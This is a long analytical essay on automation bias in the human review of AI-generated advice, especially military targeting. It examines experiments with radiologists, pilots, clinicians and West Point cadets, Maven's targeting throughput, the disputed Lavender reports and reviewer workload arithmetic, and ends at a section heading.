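A label can make a harmless cue look suspicious. An analyst who opens a track marked "suspected smuggler" may see a sharp turn as an attempt to escape, although fishing boats also turn sharply. If 8% of such alerts are correct and smugglers make that turn twice as often as harmless boats, the turn raises the probability of smuggling to about 15%. But if the software already used the turn to calculate its score, the probability should stay at 8%, because raising it would count the same evidence twice. Few screens would show the analyst whether the score already includes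 the turn.

A suggested answer can strongly affect the judgement of trained people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

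These large falls overstate the harm of incorrect suggestions, because the higher figures already include the benefit of correct ones. The harm is the difference from unaided reading, which the experiment did not measure because the radiologists rated no mammograms without a suggestion. The experiment also cannot show whether the radiologists saw the images differently after reading the suggestion or saw them accurately and deferred to it.

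Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis. By that finding, the recommendation "strike this building with this munition" carries more risk of bias than the detection "vehicle here, 0.7", even if both are based on the same image.

### Counting both kinds of error

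A fair measure of reliance has to record whether the advice was right and what the reviewer did with it.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Good advice lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Machine error gets through | Machine error caught |

The absence of an alert has to count as advice too, meaning "nothing here needs attention". Otherwise the table leaves out omission errors.

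An overall agreement rate counts both the right advice and the wrong advice that a reviewer follows. A reviewer who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be careless, or may be working with software that is right 95% of the time. Two separate rates are more useful: the share of wrong advice that the reviewer follows and the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects.

Improving one of those rates can easily worsen the other. Suppose the software gives 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations.

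| Reviewer | Right advice rejected, of 80 | Wrong advice followed, of 20 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Told to be sceptical | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Given better evidence | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The sceptical reviewer catches seven more machine errors but rejects 16 more good recommendations. Scepticism makes the reviewer demand more evidence before accepting any recommendation, so the reviewer also rejects some correct ones that rest on thin evidence. Better evidence can reduce both missed errors and wrongful rejections because it helps the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which scepticism alone does not.

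A higher total number of errors may still be acceptable if some errors do more harm than others. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the trusting reviewer's weighted errors total 64 and the sceptical reviewer's total 45. A rescue watch might reverse the weights for alerts about sinking boats, which would favour the trusting reviewer.

Counting how often people follow wrong advice can overstate the advice's effect, because people sometimes make the same mistake without it. In an early aviation study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's wrong instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. With an ordinary checklist, 25% made the same error, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 percentage points of the error rate.

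The strictest way to measure the effect of advice is to record a person's own answer first, then show the advice and see whether the answer changes. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, describes one such study, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for wrong advice in 6% of cases. People followed wrong advice far more often in the other experiments, partly because the 6% counts only decisions that the advice demonstrably reversed. The figure may also understate the problem in a command centre, where the advice usually arrives before the reviewer has formed a view.

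### Conflicting results and newer AI

Pooled results suggest a smaller effect than the classic experiments do. Goddard and colleagues combined four healthcare studies and found that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no support. If 20 doctors in 100 would have made the mistake unaided, about 25 would make it with bad advice. They also found that most studies showed better overall performance with decision support, which fits the net gain in Skitka's experiment.

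It is less clear whether automation bias requires a heavy workload. Research on cockpits and control rooms treated the bias as a problem of divided attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and also found it in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They concluded that mental load within the task may matter more than the number of tasks. They also warned that few studies had tested the bias for statistical significance against a control group.

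A direct test by the same research group complicates their explanation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that people followed between 52% and 66% of wrong prescribing alerts across three versions of a task. Making the task more complex or interrupting it did not change the bias, though the complex version may not have been hard enough. For now, a command shouldn't assume that a quiet shift protects its reviewers from this bias.

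Experience does not reliably prevent these errors either. The senior radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than the juniors but still failed more than half the time. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that expertise helps people recognise a wrong answer, but long familiarity with a dependable system makes them less likely to look for what it has missed.

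Research on newer tools has not settled these disputes. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed studies of AI aids for clinicians and found that the aids improved decisions in some cases but not others, often for unclear reasons. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a modern language model gave them wrong answers.

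A second randomised experiment was less conclusive. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw an AI system's suggested diagnosis in some consultations but not in others, where the system ran in the background. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%) if they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they did not. The difference of about 16 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one. Because doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, the AI probably did not cause all 29 errors.

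Language models may add a problem that older aids did not have. A model can write about a suspected weapons store in the same confident tone whether its sources are strong or weak, and that tone could lead reviewers to believe it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

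## Experiments with cadets, officers and simulated targeting tasks

A few newer experiments on automation bias use military tasks, such as telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and two of them recruited officer cadets. In all of them, some people abandoned their own answers because an adviser disagreed. It is much less certain whether military training makes people better at resisting wrong advice, although one study claims some evidence that it does.

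### Telling friend from foe with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test pictures in which some features were partly or completely hidden, with 10 seconds for each easier picture and 7 for each harder one.

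After most answers, an adviser gave its identification, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst and whether its advice was right. They also varied its credentials, so that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" while others were still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts that people with the least AI background change their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

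Some of the people who changed their answers were correcting errors, because the adviser was sometimes right. This result therefore does not necessarily mean that a little knowledge of AI leads to over-trust, although it is often interpreted that way. Following an adviser with extensive training is also reasonable for someone who does little better than guessing. The average person got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

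The fall to 16% is also based on data from few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people got full marks on both quiz questions about AI. The prediction at the top of the scale therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

A less prominent result is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they took it.

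Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. They could test this assumption in their next experiment.

### Cadets compared with civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 of its cadets, and 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

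The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%. The cadets also knew more about AI, and more of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

The researchers measured over-trust only in the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, a statistically significant difference. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often (44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians), which the paper classes as algorithm aversion.

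A regression later in the same paper gives over-trust rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice the earlier figures. The regression's rates are higher mainly because the researchers counted a different set of trials.

The first calculation appears to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, or 3,510 in total, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds. That makes roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the paper. For the cadets, the same arithmetic gives about 519 trials, and the paper has 516. According to the paper, the calculation includes only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but there would have been far fewer of those.

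The regression, by contrast, includes only trials with wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, counting only those trials doubles the rate.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times people changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 18.0% | 7.8% |
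| Regression's prediction for trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background, but this barely changes the figures. A command that wants to know how often wrong advice gets past a reviewer should use the 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, because reviewers can make this mistake only when the advice is wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

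The published rates probably understate how often wrong advice misled people, because it could only spoil answers that were right to begin with. If people's first answers in these rounds were as accurate as on the practice pictures, the cadets started with about 199 right answers and lost 20 (10%), while the civilians started with about 414 and lost 143 (35%). These estimates are rough because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones, but they suggest a larger gap between the groups than the published rates show.

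### How many people rejected good advice?

A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion are hard to believe. If half the advice was right, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and failed to follow it in 229, or almost 90%. The civilians' rate would be about the same. Such a high rate is especially implausible for the cadets, who could usually identify the aircraft themselves.

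The likely explanation is that the paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. If a cadet correctly answers "enemy", the AI's advice is also "enemy", and the cadet keeps that answer, the trial seems to count as a rejection of good advice, even though the cadet and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues don't say that they counted such trials, but the totals are difficult to explain otherwise.

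True aversion could be far less common. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 59 of the 258 trials. They changed their answer in 29 of those and kept it in about 30, so they would have rejected good advice in about half the trials where they needed it.

This estimate is fragile because the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, so the split may not have been exactly even. If the cadets received right advice in 242 trials instead of 258, they rejected it in about three-quarters of the cases where they needed it. The published totals therefore can't show whether cadets were more averse than civilians, less averse or about the same. Counting only the trials in which the adviser and the person disagreed would answer that question.

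Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether someone who keeps a wrong answer distrusts the AI or is simply confident in the answer. It also can't measure omission errors. In the rounds without advice, people gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment never tested whether they would relax because the AI had raised no alarm.

### When nobody can check the evidence

In the easier rounds, the pictures contained enough information to identify the aircraft. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when such evidence is no longer available.

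Participants carried out a simulated drone mission and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight greyscale images one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, and answered again. They then decided whether to fire a missile.

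The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its opinion was random.

| | University laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
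| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants' final identifications were correct less than half the time when the robot disagreed. Participants in both experiments also acted on their new identifications when deciding whether to fire a missile. They reversed the decision implied by their first answer in 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

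Holbrook and colleagues call this a dramatic tendency to over-trust unreliable AI, though the participants had almost no way to discover that the robot was guessing. Nobody told them which answers had been right, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four of the 12 rounds, while the random robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference or know what it meant.

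It was therefore reasonable to give the robot some weight, particularly for a participant who was unsure. In the laboratory, people who changed their answer had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The mistake was to assume that a machine with no track record was good at the task. Online participants rated the robots' ability 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

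The robot also influenced participants when it agreed with them. If they then kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, even though the robot's opinions were random and so gave no evidence that they were right. A commander may similarly be reassured when an analyst and the software reach the same conclusion, but that reassurance is justified only if the software is accurate and the analyst judged the evidence separately.

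The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, people followed a life-sized humanoid in the room about as readily as its image on a screen. Online, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. A command centre that avoided humanlike interfaces would remove only a small part of this tendency to defer.

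The participants were somewhat less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, but many still followed the robot towards a decision to kill.

These rates look much higher than those in the aircraft experiment, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The fairest comparison is with the rough estimates that 35% of civilians and 10% of cadets gave up a right answer on wrong advice. A large difference remains, plausibly because participants who saw a symbol only briefly had just their memory of it to weigh against the robot's advice. But the two experiments had different participants, advisers and tasks, so they can't prove that explanation.

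Error rates in the drone task can't be used to predict those in a strike cell. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. A real analyst can usually replay the video, ask a colleague or request another pass by the drone. The experiment is more relevant when an analyst saw something briefly and can't retrieve the footage, and the software's advice sounds certain.

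### Advice without a right answer

Some of the hardest choices in war have no correct answer, so people's decisions can't be scored against one. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied how advice affects these choices after people have worked with their adviser for a long time.

In one experiment, 62 US military cadets spent three months of a strategy course with an assigned adviser in a simulated command-and-control room. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same kind of help, including gathering intelligence, analysing threats and validating targets.

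At the end, each cadet chose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from the deaths of all 6 million soldiers and no civilians to the deaths of all 4 million civilians and no soldiers. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, then recommended minimising civilian deaths. The cadets answered before any advice and after each recommendation.

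After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. At the end, about two-thirds of all the cadets gave the same answer as at the start, and nearly all the others had moved towards protecting civilians.

The robot and the human appear equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. No group reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them again. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the return towards protecting civilians may reflect an existing preference more than the influence of the second recommendation.

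In their written explanations, several cadets in the robot group said they did not trust a computer's morals, and one wrote that the robot "only sees the end goal". Yet this group changed its answers about as often as the cadets with a human adviser. Very few cadets said they were just following the adviser. Those who changed their answers usually gave their own reasons, such as the lower number of deaths.

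This differs from the automation bias measured in the aircraft test, because no choice here was objectively wrong. It still matters to a command, because a reviewer's written justification can be sincere and yet follow the machine's framing of the problem, so it does not prove that the reviewer decided independently.

### Does military training protect against over-trust?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians because of their military education and experience with AI, but say they can't prove this. The idea is plausible, because West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and how to use AI responsibly. One of the three authors works there, so she knows the training well, but her position also makes an outside replication desirable.

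The evidence for their view includes the cadets' response to how much the adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper doesn't explain why its summary tables show higher overall rates of changing, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

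Trusting a well-tested system more would ordinarily be reasonable, since such a system is usually more accurate. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random whether or not the adviser had finished its testing, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy. The same habit would mislead them if a vendor exaggerated its test results, though it would serve them well if the test report were honest.

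Skill is a simpler explanation for the cadets' resistance. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has little reason to accept an AI's claim that it is hostile, whatever they have learned about automation. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. But the practice test was crude, with only five pictures and two possible answers. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment groups lucky guessers with people who have mastered the task, and the remaining gap probably still includes some of the effect of skill.

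Knowledge of AI explains less of the cadets' advantage than the paper's theory would suggest. The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background and the civilians 0.25. If that difference had protected the cadets, the regression should have shown that people with higher scores followed wrong advice less often, but it showed no detectable link. The regression tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall, like the one in the nine-country study. Even so, the paper gives no direct evidence that learning about AI caused the cadets' better results.

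The two groups differed in other ways too. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. A larger share of cadets (59%) than civilians (36%) had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took theirs in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many students. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft pictures had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The unchanged pictures rule out an easier test, but not a general increase in caution among young people. A new civilian sample from 2025 would have been a better comparison.

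Researchers could isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the test. If the cadets who took the course first followed wrong advice less often, neither admission to West Point nor the year of the survey could explain the difference.

Real accidents show that trained crews can rely too much on automated systems or wrongly reject their output. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence units were involved in two accidents that killed three people after automated systems misidentified friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but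 the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

These cases show that training isn't enough by itself, but they don't show that it is useless, because nobody knows how often less well-trained crews would have failed in the same positions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on army and navy air-defence incidents and warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into crucial and even obvious errors. They see training as one way to reduce it, alongside better design and procedures. If a Patriot crew's standing practice is to leave the system in automatic mode, a lecture on automation bias won't solve that problem.

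Surveys of officers can't settle the dispute either, because they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Lushenko and Sparrow as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. That is encouraging, but the cadets with the robot adviser also expressed distrust, and about half the group changed their answers anyway.

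None of these four experiments tested serving operators or complete crews. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches of the military. These groups may do better than cadets because they know the equipment, or worse because they have got used to a system that is usually right, as the experienced pilots in the 1998 study may have done. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how a sergeant would behave after six months of night shifts with the same detector. The cadets also earned course credit for finishing it, regardless of how many aircraft they got wrong.

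## How time pressure and volume shrink the check

The cadets at West Point had ten test pictures to judge, but a small team in a command centre may face thousands of cues in a shift and can give each one only a little attention.

### Minutes per cue

Suppose 20 reviewers work a 12-hour shift and receive 5,000 cues. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 2.9 minutes per cue. If every cue needs two reviewers, each has 1.4 minutes to check it. These figures assume that the reviewers spend the whole shift checking cues. If meals, handovers and phone calls take up a quarter of the shift, they have 2.2 minutes per cue, or 1.1 minutes each with two reviewers.

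If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same team can complete 1,440 checks in a shift, or 29% of the 5,000 cues. Checking them all would take about 70 reviewers, or about 140 if two people must check each cue.

### Why delays grow near full load

Utilisation is the number of cues that arrive divided by the number the team can review in the same time. If each check takes ten minutes, the team can review 1,440 of the 5,000 cues that arrive in a shift. Its utilisation is therefore 347%, and 3,560 cues are left unchecked.

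Delays become serious well before utilisation reaches 100%. Suppose a check takes three minutes, so the 20 reviewers can handle 400 cues an hour. At 90% utilisation, 360 cues arrive each hour and the team has room for 40 more. If a satellite pass suddenly adds 320 cues, the team needs eight hours to catch up. At 60% utilisation it would need two hours, and at 97.5% it would need 32. Halving the spare capacity doubles the recovery time, so each additional point of utilisation lengthens recovery by more than the one before.

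Queues form even without a surge, because cues arrive in bunches and some checks take longer than others. The table shows how long a cue waits before anyone opens it, based on a standard queueing model with random arrivals and highly variable checks that average three minutes.

| Utilisation | One reviewer working alone | 20 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | 12 seconds |
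| 90% | 27 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 14 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a single shift could end before the longest queues build up. A large team copes much better because one of its members is usually about to finish a check. But a command with 20 analysts may have only one lawyer or one Persian linguist on duty, and cues that need that person will wait about as long as those in the middle column.

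A team that falls behind can let cues wait, leave the lowest-ranked ones unopened, or spend less time on each. If cues wait, a vehicle may have moved by the time anyone looks. Shorter checks are tempting because they clear the backlog. If reviewers cut a ten-minute check to 2.9 minutes, utilisation falls from 347% to 100%, and a commander who monitors only the queue will think the problem is solved.

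Rushed reviewers probably start by skipping the steps that require another system or person, such as finding the original video, checking the date of a building record or asking a colleague. They still look at the picture and its label because those are already on the screen.

### Maven's 5,000 targets a day

Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). If the number of reviewers stayed the same, the time available for each target at full capacity fell by 80%.

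Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. This is one man's experience, and a reviewer working with a very accurate detector would also accept one cue after another. But the targeter had little idea why the software had flagged these targets, which is more worrying because it left him little basis for spotting a wrong one.

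Some accounts confuse the number of targets the system can process in a day, 5,000, with the number of strikes commanders approve. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising an excerpt from Manson's book, writes that US forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then 5,000 with language models. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official for the fivefold increase and describes it as a gain in targeting speed.

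The war with Iran suggests that "hitting" is the wrong word. Manson told Hendrix in early April that US Central Command had reported more than 12,000 targets hit since the campaign began, or about 300 a day over 40 days. Even the first day's total, just over 1,000, was far below 5,000. This doesn't necessarily mean that people rejected thousands of proposed targets a day, because the public figures don't show how many targets Maven proposed or whether it ever ran at full capacity.

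Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That statement could be true whether an analyst spent two hours or two minutes on the target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

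Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 20-person figure comes from the best-known measure of Maven's productivity. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the main US cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and Probasco describes it as widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

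This is good evidence that far fewer people can move a target from detection to firing, but it is almost no evidence about the quality of their work, because the comparison covers efficiency and leaves out how many wrong targets each cell selected. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so the corps did not work under wartime conditions. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. A team working to that standard has less reason to measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

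The headcount may also overstate how much labour Maven saved. At least 21 software and AI companies helped to develop the system, and a count of the cell's members leaves out their engineers' work. Other technology had also improved since 2003, so Maven may not account for all of the saving.

CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour, because people can validate the software's labels in the same interface. It gives no error rates to support this. Being able to reject a wrong label easily helps only if reviewers have time to notice the error.

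### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious claims about rushed checks come from Gaza, and they are disputed. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. In the first, mainly about Gospel, anonymous sources in the Israeli military said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory and said there was no time to examine a target in depth.

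In the second investigation, a source said staff usually spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The report also said the system made errors in about 10% of cases, including some where it marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

The Israeli military rejects this account and says analysts check each target themselves. In its response to the second report, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack.

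If the military is right, the 20-second check may have been the last step after a fuller examination, and the 10% may describe entries in a database rather than the people attacked. If the anonymous sources are right, the check was often the only human safeguard, and a very weak one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 95 of those belong to men, checking that each target is male would remove only five errors.

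Settling the dispute would require review logs that show who examined each name, for how long and with what evidence. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of these systems "alleged", but their conclusion that Israel broke the law depends on the reports being accurate.

The reported volume doesn't fully explain the short checks. At 100 targets a day, even a single reviewer on a 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each, and ten reviewers would have more than an hour. Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people, which would have added a lot of work. But staff also seem to have been under pressure from above. A source in the first investigation said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

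Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, meaning one the organisation creates for itself. A commander can relieve it by dropping the quota. Amoroso and colleagues add that an analyst who wrongly overrides the software may take the blame personally, while one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the machine. This gives even an analyst with time to spare a reason to accept the advice.

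### What a 30-second limit changed

A recent experiment seems to show that time pressure makes people more likely to follow faulty AI. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece about military AI, Gupta (2026) writes that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a wrong AI answer instead of overriding it. The figure comes from a real result, but people did not follow wrong answers three times as often.

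The experiment is the second of three in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School. They gave 485 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants had no chatbot for one randomly chosen puzzle. For the other six, they could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give sometimes the right answer and sometimes the tempting wrong one. The researchers gave 228 randomly chosen participants 30 seconds per puzzle and set no time limit for the other 257.

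| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers by regular chatbot users when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct answers by regular chatbot users when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The first two rows cover only the roughly half of cases in which people consulted the chatbot. They followed wrong answers slightly less often with the time limit.

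The tripled odds come from comparing people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle correctly. The time limit cut the second group from about 18% of cases to 6%, while the share who rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one rose from about 6% to 14%. People still resisted the chatbot nearly as often, but they had less time to work out the right answer. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 3.19 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

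Whether this matters to a strike cell depends on what the reviewer has to decide. If the reviewer can only accept or reject a target, rejecting a wrong one is enough, and the time limit hardly affected how often people did the equivalent. But the fall in correct answers is a serious problem if the reviewer also has to identify the object.

Accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 percentage points under the time limit, so time does matter. But extra time isn't enough by itself, since people with no limit still followed about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had no time limit, people rejected 20% of wrong answers under ordinary conditions and 42% when they were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each answer was right.

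The participants, who were members of the public and users of a university laboratory, solved short puzzles, so the percentages can't be used to predict how an analyst would do with three minutes of drone video.

### When speed frees time for hard cases

Supporters of decision support reasonably reply that much of the time it saves was never spent on judgement. Drew Cukor told an interviewer quoted by CSIS that, before these tools existed, 97% of the effort went into gathering data and only 3% into analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people had worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. If software does that work, analysts could spend far longer on each target even though the whole process takes less time.

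This holds only if the number of targets grows more slowly than the time available to analyse them. If Cukor's percentages are taken literally and gathering data no longer takes any time, the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis. But by Hvylya's figures, computer vision and language models together raised the daily number of targets from under 100 to 5,000, at least a fiftyfold increase. At that capacity, each target would get at least a third less human analysis than before.

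The 18th Airborne comparison suggests the same thing. Three per cent of 2,000 people is equivalent to 60 full-time analysts, while the new cell had about 20 people in total. If the cell handled the same number of targets, it could have spent at most a third as much analysis time on each. Cukor's percentages were a rough estimate and may not describe the 2003 cell, and software now does some of the analysis. Even so, the published figures give little reason to think that the saved time went into more careful human checks.

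The reply is more convincing when a command keeps the number of cues fixed and can tell which ones are hard. In the example of 20 reviewers and 5,000 cues, suppose 4,500 are easy and take one minute each. The team then has 9,900 minutes for the other 500, or almost 20 minutes each instead of 2.9. But if 1% of the cues sorted as easy are wrong, reviewers will spend only one minute on each of those 45 errors, so the rules for deciding which cues are easy matter a great deal.

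An accurate tool may also help more when time is short. In the Wharton experiment, when the chatbot was right, its regular users scored 39 percentage points above the unaided level with a 30-second limit and 33 points above it with no limit. The comparison is imperfect because these people chose to use the chatbot often, while the unaided figure covers everyone.

Faster software helps less when people must verify its output before acting. Amoroso and colleagues consider software that would detect a nuclear missile launch sooner. Leaders typically have less than 30 minutes between launch and impact, so even a few minutes' extra warning could be valuable. But officers would have to confirm the detection, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the software raises the alarm four minutes earlier but its output takes six extra minutes to verify, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

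## How a proposed target is checked before a strike

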